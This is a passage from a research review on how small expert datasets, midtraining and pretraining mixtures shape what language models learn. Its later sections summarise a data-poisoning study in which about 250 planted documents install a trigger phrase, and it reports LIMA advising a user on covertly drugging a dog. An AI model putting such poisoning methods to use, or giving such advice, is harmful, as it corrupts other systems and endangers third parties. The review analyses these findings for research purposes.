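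Muennighoff and colleagues reported a starting score of 26.7% for that same model, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. *LIMOPro* (2025) tested both finished models under the same set-up and reported 37.9% for s1 and 56.7% for LIMO.

### Does the small set teach or only elicit?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason is already in the model after pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this interpretation. Ye and colleagues tested a version of it by fine-tuning Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size with less mathematics in its pretraining, on the same 817 problems. Qwen1.5 scored 10.0%, while Qwen2.5 scored 57.1%. The effect of the examples clearly depends on what the model already knows. But prior knowledge also helps a model learn new things faster, so the result is consistent with fine-tuning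 either teaching the model to reason or activating an ability it already had.

If the examples only elicit abilities the model already has, adding more should soon stop helping. The evidence is mixed. *LIMI* (2025) reports that training on 78 selected demonstrations of agent work, such as multi-step coding, gave a score of 73.5%, compared with 47.8% for a set of 10,000. But *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that performance was still rising at 500,000 reasoning examples. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared selection with quantity. A random set of 1,000 examples gave 28.4% on hard problems, and doubling it to 2,000 added 7 points. Choosing the 1,000 for their similarity to the test questions added 5 points, even though this gave selection an unfair advantage.

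*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) offers a theory in which a curated subset beats the full data only for certain combinations of data size and quality. The model's capability also matters. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that models with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long worked solutions, as one would expect if smaller models have fewer existing abilities for such examples to bring out.

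Studies of the internals of reasoning models don't settle whether s1 and LIMO drew out abilities their base models already had. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) switched on reasoning behaviours in pretrained models by adding vectors to their internal activations. It concludes that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on another model's reasoning teach "fundamentally different things", so evidence that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities doesn't show that such fine-tuning does too.

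The table above suggests a rough compromise. The first 1,000 examples gave about half of the improvement that DeepSeek got from 800,000, and such a steep start looks like elicitation. The other half took hundreds of times more data. (The two sets came from different teacher models, so this is only a rough division.)

### A richer stage near the end

Developers of large models now apply the same idea on a much bigger scale, through midtraining. *Olmo 3* documents one case in detail. Midtraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took about a day and a half, compared with about 44 days for pretraining. The model then trained on 100 billion tokens of long documents, followed by fine-tuning on demonstrations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The midtraining mixture was as follows, with related sources added together.

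| Type of data in midtraining | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages, mostly high-quality or scientific | 27.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3% |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0% |

This late set is small only compared with the pretraining data, since it has over 130,000 times as many tokens as LIMA's set. Models wrote or rewrote more than half of it, sometimes starting from a small amount of human-written material. For example, the Olmo team generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. With solutions and discussions, these came to 1.14 billion tokens. In a short training trial on equal parts of this data and web text, the model's score on MATH's test problems rose by 13.2 points.

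The team chose most sources through trials like this one. In a typical trial, they trained a model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate source and 5 billion of web text while the learning rate fell, then compared the result with a run on web text alone. They then used the promising sources in full runs of 100 billion tokens. Including reasoning and instruction data raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7 before any fine-tuning. A mixture with more mathematics, code and reasoning but no question-and-answer or instruction data raised the mathematics score from 57.3 to 60.8 but lowered the score on non-science multiple-choice questions from 77.4 to 69.6.

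### Midtraining as a bridge

The Olmo trials show which sources helped one family of models, but they don't explain why a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning should help. Emmy Liu, Graham Neubig and Chenyan Xiong studied this with controlled experiments in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 128 billion tokens each. They trained a control model only on ordinary web text. For the others, from some point in training onwards, they replaced 5% to 20% of the web text with code, mathematics, instructions, general questions and answers, or better web pages. They then fine-tuned every model on four small sets (Python code, school mathematics, science questions and LIMA's 1,000 examples) and measured the loss on held-out examples.

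Midtraining helped mainly when it matched the fine-tuning data, and most of all for code and mathematics. In the largest model, code midtraining cut the loss on Python from 2.264 to 2.091, and mathematics midtraining cut the loss on mathematics from 0.956 to 0.918. The instruction mixture had almost no effect, even for LIMA, where the loss was slightly higher than without it. This is some evidence against the idea that midtraining on instructions prepares a model for a small set of demonstrations, but the models were tiny and the study measured loss rather than the quality of answers.

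The "bridge" in the title refers to the distance between datasets. By a simple measure of token similarity, web text scores 0.54 against Python code, and a blend of web text with 29% code scores 0.70. Midtraining mixtures tended to help more when they closed more of the gap to the fine-tuning data, with a correlation of 0.87 in the smallest models. Code and mathematics are further from ordinary web text than chat answers are, so there is more of a gap to close.

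Liu, Neubig and Xiong also compared a mixture with a complete switch to specialised data. In the 160-million-parameter model, the loss on Python was 2.382 with no code stage, 2.283 after a switch to pure code and 2.205 with a 20% mixture, even though the mixture contained only about half as many code tokens as the pure code stage. But the mixture began a tenth of the way through the run, while the pure code began about two-thirds of the way through. When the 20% mixture began at 105 billion tokens, the loss was 2.374, barely better than with no code. Starting later also meant less code in total, so this doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Still, in these runs a long mixture worked better than a brief one at the very end.

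### Style or disposition

Critics of the small late set argue that it changes how a model's answers sound more than what the model tends to do, especially in situations unlike the examples. LIMA provides some evidence for this. Its training set included 13 prompts with harmful or toxic content, each with a partial or full refusal. The finished model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. One user described a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural". The model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. It may have learned to refuse requests that sound bad without learning to avoid harm, or 13 refusals may have been too few to cover many kinds of implied harm.

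Research on how fine-tuning works supports the same conclusion. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic words and preserves the model's representations of meaning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related hypothesis that the gains from safety training come from small changes in the direction of the model's decisions.

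Defenders can answer that s1 and LIMO raised scores on hard examinations, which a change of tone wouldn't do. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA also cut its failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. A more formal defence appears in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, which drops the talk of style and defines superficiality by the amount of information needed. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least $\delta$:

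$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Such a program might contain a compressed prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small set of extra parameters. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a pretrained model makes this length very short. With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, the largest Olmo 3 model solved 72.2% of school mathematics problems, although it had finished only the first stage of pretraining. No pretrained model in the study solved more than 29.6% without help. The definition is also consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' result, because the highest scores may require far more information than good ones.

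A few hundred bytes changed how many problems the model got right, so a small set can affect more than style. This doesn't show that the model's disposition changed, because the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and none tested what the model does when a harmful request looks innocent. If so few bytes can select a good behaviour, that helps safety, but a later round of fine-tuning may need as few to select a different one.

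## The case for spreading expert data through pretraining

If expert data is saved for the end of training, the model has only a short run to learn from it, its internal features have already formed, and later training can undo what it learns. The alternative is to mix the expert data into general text from early on, at a few per cent of the tokens or less, so that the model sees it many times over a long run. Supporters claim that the model then learns the material more generally, because it has less chance to memorise it, and that what it learns lasts longer. This approach can be combined with a final stage on expert data, and in most of the experiments below the researchers also fine-tuned on similar data afterwards.

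### The same data, with and without an early start

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* tests this most directly, with domain text standing in for expert data. The researchers collected about 300 million tokens each of symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly web text, with one kind of domain text making up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the total. A 2% share means 13 passes over the domain text, and a 5% share means 33.

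They then fine-tuned every model on the domain text alone, repeating it until the model's loss on held-out text from the same domain stopped falling. They searched for the best learning rate in each case. A model that had never seen the domain text in pretraining could therefore catch up if all it lacked was repetition.

It didn't catch up. The table compares models with an early share of domain text to models that got it only in fine-tuning.

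| Domain text | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Part of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The last column compares the small model with one three times its size that saw domain text only in fine-tuning. On proofs, the small model did better. DatologyAI, the company behind the study, says on its website that the small model beat the larger one by 33%, which is misleading. The 33% means that the small model's improvement was a third larger than the gap between the two sizes, and the figures in the table imply that this gap was only about 1% of the loss. The larger model was easy to beat on proofs because tripling the size hardly helped there.

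Small differences in loss can still matter. When expert data made up 2% of the pretraining data, accuracy was up to 6 percentage points higher than with fine-tuning alone on multiple-choice mathematics problems, and up to 4 points higher on music theory.

Including domain text in pretraining also reduced forgetting. At the end of pretraining, models with and without domain text predicted general web text about equally well. But when fine-tuning began, models new to the domain had a higher loss on it and needed larger changes to their parameters, which damaged more of their general knowledge. When the researchers replayed general text by mixing 10% or 20% of it into fine-tuning on music, overfitting slowed, but the models that had seen domain text in pretraining still did better, as they did without replay.

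### Why 33 diluted passes overfit less than a few concentrated ones

A model overfits when its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on held-out text stops falling or rises. In fine-tuning, held-out loss began to rise after about five passes over the data. Yet the music model that had made 33 passes over the data in pretraining overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that had not trained on it before.

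*The Finetuner's Fallacy* attributes this to the general text around the domain text, which makes memorising harder. The interval between repeats of a passage could explain how. At a 5% share, the model trains on 6 billion tokens between repeats, 5.7 billion of them general text. In fine-tuning, the interval is 300 million tokens, all from the domain. To memorise a passage, the model has to change its parameters in ways that help with little else, and other updates have more opportunity to overwrite those changes over 6 billion tokens. Every batch contains some music, so every batch reinforces changes that help with music notation in general. Dilution therefore favours the general pattern over the particular passage, much as averaging over many examples favours the right label over random errors.

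Including expert data in pretraining also shortens fine-tuning, the stage where the model risks memorising that data. A model that starts fine-tuning with a lower domain loss has less to learn, so the developer can stop before it memorises much. This explanation is probably incomplete, since replay also dilutes the domain text but didn't have the same effect. The study doesn't establish why.

Dilution only delays overfitting. The researchers fitted the held-out loss after $T$ tokens of pretraining as a sum of two parts:

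$$L_{\text{test}}(T) = \left(A\,T^{-a} + C\right) + B\,T^{g}$$

The bracket is the loss on the repeated domain text, which falls as training continues. The last term is the gap between held-out and training loss, which grows, but more slowly than $T$ because $g$ is below 1. All the constants except $A$ depend on the share. With a 10% share of music, the gap began to grow faster than the training loss fell between 50 and 70 billion tokens, after roughly 17 to 23 passes. The best share gets smaller as runs get longer. A 5% share did better in longer runs, and a 2% share was best beyond about 240 billion tokens.

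### Where the advantage runs out

The advice to start early depends on having a lot of domain data. The researchers repeated the music experiment with subsets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. In runs of 40 billion tokens, early mixing still helped with both. In runs of 120 billion tokens or more, the benefit shrank and early mixing sometimes did harm, because even a tiny share of music data repeated the subset too many times. For example, a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run is about 67 passes over the 3-million-token subset.

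For the 30-million-token set, adding the music late in pretraining worked better. The researchers took a model that had trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and made the music 1% of the next 20 billion tokens, which is about seven passes over the set. After fine-tuning, this model beat those trained on the music from the beginning. With the 3-million-token set, the same method meant 67 passes, and the model still overfitted badly.

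This is a serious limit for expert data in the strict sense. A set of 300 million tokens equals 60,000 specialist articles of 5,000 tokens each, or 400 times the set Zhou and colleagues used for LIMA. An organisation with a large archive may have that much text, but a team of toxicologists writing model answers won't. The results for small sets suggest that such a team should add its data late in pretraining or find a way to expand it.

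The gain also shrinks when the general data already covers the domain. The researchers trained small models to translate English into Japanese and varied how much ordinary Japanese text they saw in pretraining. Early translation examples reduced the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the pretraining text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. Standard measures of similarity between datasets tracked this trend well, but they gave conflicting results on which of music, proofs and chemistry was closest to web text. The loss of a general model after fine-tuning on the domain was a better guide. The higher that loss, the more it would have helped to introduce the domain data early.

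DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these conclusions. In *DatologyAI raises \$46M Series A*, Morcos describes its business as an automated data curation platform that helps customers train better and smaller models. The study reports the cases where its recommendation fails, but independent evidence still matters more here than usual.

### Breadth early, quality late

Some of that evidence comes from *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia and three universities. It trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on general data. For the others, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the data. Each model's questions came from a large, varied set of 336 billion tokens with uneven quality, a small set of 1.2 million carefully selected examples with long reasoning, or both. The small set stands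 in for expert data, although strong models wrote its reasoning.

The table gives average scores after pretraining and after fine-tuning on the careful set. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so scores can't be compared across the two columns.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with fine-tuning data doubled | – | 34.0 |
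| Careful set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7, and the one with no early reasoning data averaged 37.9. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for weak pretraining, but their test somewhat favors early data. The models given reasoning data in pretraining had seen 200 billion extra tokens of it, and doubling the fine-tuning set almost certainly added far fewer. The result shows that a lot of early reasoning data helps, but not that the same tokens would have helped less if added later.

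In pretraining, variety mattered more than quality. The large set raised the average by 11 points and the careful set by 2. Repetition may explain part of this gap, because 1.2 million examples can't fill 200 billion tokens without many passes. Adding the careful set to the large one made no difference by the end of pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the model that had seen both was 4 points ahead of the one that had seen only the large set. A developer who tested only before fine-tuning would have missed this benefit.

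The order reversed in fine-tuning, where the three front-loaded models averaged 45.0 with the careful set and 31.5 with the large one. The model with no reasoning data in pretraining averaged 29.9 after fine-tuning on the careful set, barely below the front-loaded models fine-tuned on the large set, and it beat them by 10 points in mathematics. For the model pretrained on the large set, doubling the amount of that data in fine-tuning cut the mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5. So including reasoning data in pretraining does little to make up for poorly chosen fine-tuning data.

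"Quality" in these experiments may largely mean answer length. When the researchers kept only the answers in the large set longer than 4,096 tokens, the average score after fine-tuning rose from 32.8 to 42.7. Short answers in the last stage of training may teach a model to stop reasoning early. Short answers also had an advantage that the overall average doesn't show, since fine-tuning on the large set gave better scores for following instructions.

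### Teaching behaviour from the start

Researchers had already tried the same approach to teach models behaviour rather than knowledge and skills such as music and mathematics. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using automatic scorers instead of human judges. In one experiment, a classifier rated every sentence for toxicity, and the training program put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence and which marker goes with each. To get acceptable text, the user gives the model the "good" marker first.

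This reduced the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Markers let a model learn from bad text without imitating it. Deleting the worst documents was also effective, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did.

To test timing, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had finished 50% or 90% of their training and used markers only for the rest. On a task about not revealing personal information, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. An automated attacker searching for harmful prompts needed ten rounds to make the model trained with markers throughout behave as badly as a late-marked model did after one round. The attacker was still making progress when the test ended. The models with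 later markers were also trained on fewer marked sentences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback's timing from the effect of its amount.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the approach to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled 10,000 examples for harmfulness, again in place of human experts, and the researchers used classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. They then changed the pretraining data in four ways:

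1. A language model rewrote mildly or moderately harmful pages so that they explained the harm. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism.
2. The worst pages became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker refuses and explains why.
3. A language model turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved.
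4. Unsafe passages received a warning tag at 5% of their positions. When the finished model writes an answer, a search program can drop continuations that are likely to lead to the tag.

All the models received nearly the same instruction training, including examples of refusals, and all of them looked safe. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

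| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| Full method, including the warning tag | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, possibly because it had never seen how to respond to such material. The additions made the model safer, and the improvement outlasted a round of fine-tuning that undid much of the ordinary model's safety training. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers used the warning tag only in instruction training, compared with about 8% when they used it in pretraining. Average scores on general tests hardly changed (42.8% before and 42.9% with refusals and moral education), so the safety gains didn't come from making the model less capable.

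However, safety data was plentiful in this study, with 100 billion tokens in the rewritten pages alone. The scarce part was the judgement in 10,000 labels and a few carefully written instructions, which the researchers used language models to expand until it could fill a large part of pretraining. A developer with a few hundred expert demonstrations would have to do something similar, and any systematic error in the labels or instructions would then spread through all of that text. Later experiments have varied when safety data enters pretraining, but this study didn't. It also isn't fully independent of *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, because Pratyush Maini helped lead both.

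*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar effect for skills. Mixing even a small fraction of the later training data into pretraining helped models retain their skills when fine-tuned on something else. Methods that restrain the later updates helped further. The paper analyses the effect in a two-layer linear model where some input features are active only in the specialised data. Fine-tuning on other data never activates those features, so a skill that relies on them should be harder to overwrite than one built from features that all the data share.

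### Most developers can't rerun pretraining

The obvious objection is cost. Most organisations that hold expert data do not pretrain models. Thomson Reuters, for example, owns 175 years of legal, tax and news material. Chen, Parker and colleagues explain in *Thomson* that the company built its own model by continuing to train open-weight Qwen models, because full pretraining is too expensive for most organisations. The final training run of the larger model cost under \$450,000, and the whole project about \$40 million. On the company's own tests, the average legal score rose from 73.3 to 78.4, while coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, says the company has used less than a tenth of its content in continued pretraining so far.

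DatologyAI, a partner in that project, reports that a midtraining stage for Thomson Reuters used less than 1% as many tokens as the base model's pretraining and improved legal scores by 5%. Its customers evidently find late mixing worth paying for. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen* describes other companies that specialise open-weight models in the same way, and notes that Databricks stopped work on its own general model because of the cost.

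*The Finetuner's Fallacy* replies that the cost of running a model matters too. A small model with domain knowledge is cheaper to run than a large one without it, and by the paper's estimate, the savings from using the 1-billion-parameter model cover the cost of pretraining it after about 1 trillion tokens of use. But the 3-billion-parameter model it was compared with had trained on only 200 billion tokens. Developers can download SmolLM3, which trained on 11.2 trillion, 56 times as many. Few organisations could match that much general training, and the study doesn't test whether including domain text early in pretraining would make up for the lack of it.

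For a company that is pretraining a model anyway, making expert data 1% or 2% of the training mix adds almost nothing to the cost of the run. But the data has to be ready before the run starts, and removing a mistake from the early data could mean training again. Everyone else has to start from a finished model and mix the expert data with general text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* found that such mixtures cause less forgetting than further training on specialised data alone. It also found that specialised data has to make up a smaller share of the mix when it is introduced late than when it is introduced early, so a developer who starts late can't compensate by adding more.

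## Whether the share or the number of expert examples decides

The results of two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether the share or the number of expert examples decides what a model learns from them. In one, 320,000 short biographies made up a fifth of a small model's training data, and the model learned almost none of them despite training on each about 3,000 times. In the other, 250 documents changed the behaviour of a much larger model, although they were less than two millionths of its data.

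### A share below which the model learns nothing

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, used synthetic biographies as a stand-in for expert data. A program invented each person by picking a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, then put these details into sentences with varied wording. Because the details are random, a model can't predict one person's from another's and has to store each fact separately. The researchers trained models from scratch on a mix of these biographies and educational web pages. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as one about where someone was born, and counted only exact answers as correct.

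A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. It scored 0.4%, the same as random guessing, when biographies made up 20% of the data, and 0.8% at 25%. Its score rose to 7% at a 30% share, 28% at 35%, 40% at 40% and 58% at 45%. The accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

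The low-share models might have needed more passes over the biographies, so Gu and colleagues extended some of the runs. The table compares the extended runs with shorter runs that had a larger share. The numbers of passes are approximate, and those in the 40% rows are calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Model | Share of biographies | Passes over each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 20% | 3,000 | near zero |
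| 70 million | 40% | 400 | 40% |
| 410 million | 20% | 200 | near zero |
| 410 million | 40% | 100 | 80% |

Both models learned far more with a higher share of expert examples, even in fewer passes. For the small model, halving the share from 80% to 40% roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as expected if only the number of passes mattered. Below 40%, the training needed grew much faster, and at 25% it was more than twice what even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

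Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Those runs used only 1 or 2 billion tokens, so they may show what a model learns first rather than what it can learn eventually.

### How limited capacity creates a threshold

The small model had unused capacity. Given the number of possible dates, cities, universities, majors and employers, recording one person's details takes about 46 bits, so 320,000 people take about 15 million. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that a language model can store roughly two bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for this one. The biographies would have used about a tenth of that.

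The explanation is that web text had a better use for that tenth. Gu and colleagues analyse an idealised model that makes the best possible use of a limited capacity, $M$. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, so each bit of capacity should go wherever it reduces that average most. Let $r$ be the share of expert data (written $h$ earlier), and let $p$ be how often each fact appears within the expert set. If the set contains $S$ equally common facts, $p$ is proportional to $1/S$. Using one more bit to store facts then lowers the average loss by

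$$r\,p$$

For web text, they assume that the loss falls with capacity as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, where $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. This is the pattern that language models usually follow as they get larger. Using one more bit for web text lowers the average loss by

$$(1-r)\,\alpha A\, M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A bit used for facts is worth the same amount until the model has stored every fact. A bit used for web text is worth less and less as capacity grows, because the model stores the most common patterns first. In a small model, the next web pattern is still worth more than a biography, so the biographies get no capacity at all. The threshold is the share at which the two values are equal. For small shares, where $1-r$ is close to 1, it is

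$$r_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{p \, M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Above this share, storing a biography helps the model more than storing the least useful web pattern. The biographies need little capacity in total, so the model can then store nearly all of them, and accuracy jumps instead of rising steadily. The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so in this idealised case more passes at the same share don't help.

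The formula also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. Gu and colleagues estimated that $\alpha$ is about 0.28 from the loss of different models on web text. Doubling a model's capacity should therefore divide the threshold by $2^{1.28}$, or about 2.4. They checked this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies and together made up 1% of the data. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, close to the predicted 1.283, so doubling the model's capacity divided the required frequency by about 2.2.

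The rule is less accurate across the two main experiments. The 410-million-parameter model was about six times larger than the other and had four times as many biographies to learn, so by the rule it should have needed about 40% of the smaller model's share, but its threshold was slightly higher than the smaller model's. One possible reason is that, at any given share, it made only a quarter as many passes over each biography, whereas the theory assumes that training continues until the model stops improving.

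Gu and colleagues also found some evidence using real facts. They took questions about subjects with Wikipedia articles and used page views as a rough measure of how often each subject appears in training data. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects. The popularity required fell roughly as a power of model size, at a rate that differed between families.

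### Learning more by discarding data

Because $p$ is proportional to $1/S$, a developer can get above the threshold by shrinking the expert set. Removing half the facts makes each remaining one appear twice as often, provided the set's share of the training data stays the same. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model, randomly discarding some of the 1.28 million biographies while keeping biographies at 20% of the data.

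| Biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

These scores seem to count all 1.28 million biographies, including the discarded ones. If so, the model that saw a quarter of them learned nearly all of what it saw. The table also lets us check the theory. At a 20% share, the model could learn about 720,000 biographies but not 800,000. If the theory is right, the full set should need a share of roughly a third, which is consistent with the threshold measured earlier, between 30% and 40%.

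Discarding some biographies also lowered general test scores less than raising their share did. With the full set, raising the share from 20% to 30% lowered the average score on five general tests to 2.1 percentage points below that of a model trained only on web text, and the model still learned no biographies. With 25% to 56% of the set and a 20% share, the average was about one point below that of the web-only model.

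The other remedy keeps every fact but states it in fewer words. Gu and colleagues took a 410-million-parameter model already trained on a lot of general text and continued training it on data that was 10% Wikipedia biographies, covering about 275,000 people. Discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts learned. In a separate test, they kept all the biographies and added compact lines containing only a name, birth date and occupation. The model learned about four times as many facts when these lines had a tenth as many tokens as the original biographies, and about 20 times as many when they had three tenths. Biographies and compact lines together stayed at 10% of the data, so details missing from the compact lines appeared slightly less often.

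A developer with a small model and a large archive may therefore do better to train on only the most important facts than on everything. However, the model then cannot learn what the developer discards, and it sees the remaining facts more often, which can lead to overfitting.

General text competes with expert data, but it can also help the model. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) found that a model needed a large amount of general pretraining text in the mixture to recover its accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. The study doesn't establish whether this text restored an ability the model needed for the test or made the model better at absorbing new facts. The capacity theory can't explain either effect, because it assumes the two datasets have no information in common.

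Gu and colleagues also warn against using small models to decide what a large one should train on, since a small model may learn nothing from a source that would help a larger one. *Domain2Vec* (2025) found that mixtures of web text and a knowledge-rich collection ranked almost the same on models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, which seems to contradict this warning. But it ranked the mixtures by loss on broad validation sets, which contain facts of many different frequencies. As a model grows, it passes the thresholds for learning those facts one after another, so the average loss can fall smoothly. A small model may therefore be a fair guide to average loss but a poor guide to whether a large model will learn a particular set of facts.

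### A near-constant number of documents

Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where an attacker could plant documents that teach a model to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk. Like expert examples, the planted documents are a small, uniform set within a much larger one, and it is easy to measure whether the model has learned from them.

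The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data and repeated every run with three random seeds. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce nonsense after the phrase, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's data but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest model saw over 20 times more clean text.

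Model size and the amount of clean text rose together in these runs, so their effects might have cancelled out. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the planted documents worked about equally well. They then continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that contained between 0.1% and 5% planted examples. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, whatever their share.

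Fine-tuning gave the same result over a wider range of dataset sizes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, some of them planted to make it switch from English to German after a certain phrase. At each size, between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough for the model to switch more than 80% of the time. Those examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

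The effect depended on more than the number of planted examples. In the continued training, the model needed more of them when many fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate updates containing planted examples matters too. They also found that further training on clean data can weaken the effect.

### Where the two results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once the amount of data grows with the model. In the capacity theory, a fact has to appear with a frequency of at least $f_{\text{thres}} \propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The number of appearances $n$ in a run of $D$ tokens is that frequency times $D$. If $D$ grows in proportion to model size, as it did in the main experiments with planted documents, then

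$$n_{\text{thres}} = f_{\text{thres}} \times D \;\propto\; M^{-(\alpha+1)} \times M = M^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.28, the number of appearances needed would fall by slightly more than half between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and with the measured exponent it would fall by about a third. Souly and colleagues tested only three counts, and the minimum needed was between 100 and 250 at every size, so their results can't distinguish either decline from a constant. Even separate facts may need a roughly constant number of appearances when developers enlarge the model and its data together.

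The studies conflict about what happens when the weak data grows and the model stays the same. According to the capacity theory, a fact has to appear ten times as often if there is ten times as much data. But in experiments with planted examples, a hundred times as much fine-tuning data made little difference.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this case with ordinary text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, repeating each item up to 256 times. They trained some models on 100 billion tokens and others on 500 billion, with the same insertions. On nearly all their tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the inserted text less well when trained on 500 billion tokens, although it had seen every item the same number of times. Dilution therefore matters for separate passages and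 facts. The larger model also memorised text after fewer repetitions than the smaller one, as the capacity theory predicts.

The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the shorter run. Even so, after 16 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in the missing detail of a biography with almost 100% accuracy when the researchers supplied most of the details. This appears consistent with the 30% threshold that Gu and colleagues found, because their model was 114 times smaller. Each biography in the larger model's data was about 60 times rarer than the rarest ones the smaller model could begin to learn. By their rule, a model of the larger size could learn biographies more than 200 times rarer. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested recall differently.

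The results also depend on what is measured. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text in general. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Because they compared models after similar amounts of training, a larger share also meant more corrupted text, so their experiments can't separate the effect of share from that of number. They show that a model's general quality can decline gradually as the share rises, even though a specific behaviour may appear quite suddenly once the model has seen enough examples.

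### Many separate facts or one pattern

One way to reconcile the results is to look at how much capacity the expert data needs and how much it improves the model's predictions in return. This is an interpretation, and neither study tests it. Suppose an item appears with frequency $f$, takes $c$ bits to store, and saves $s$ bits of loss each time it appears. Its value per bit of capacity is

$$v = f \times \frac{s}{c}$$

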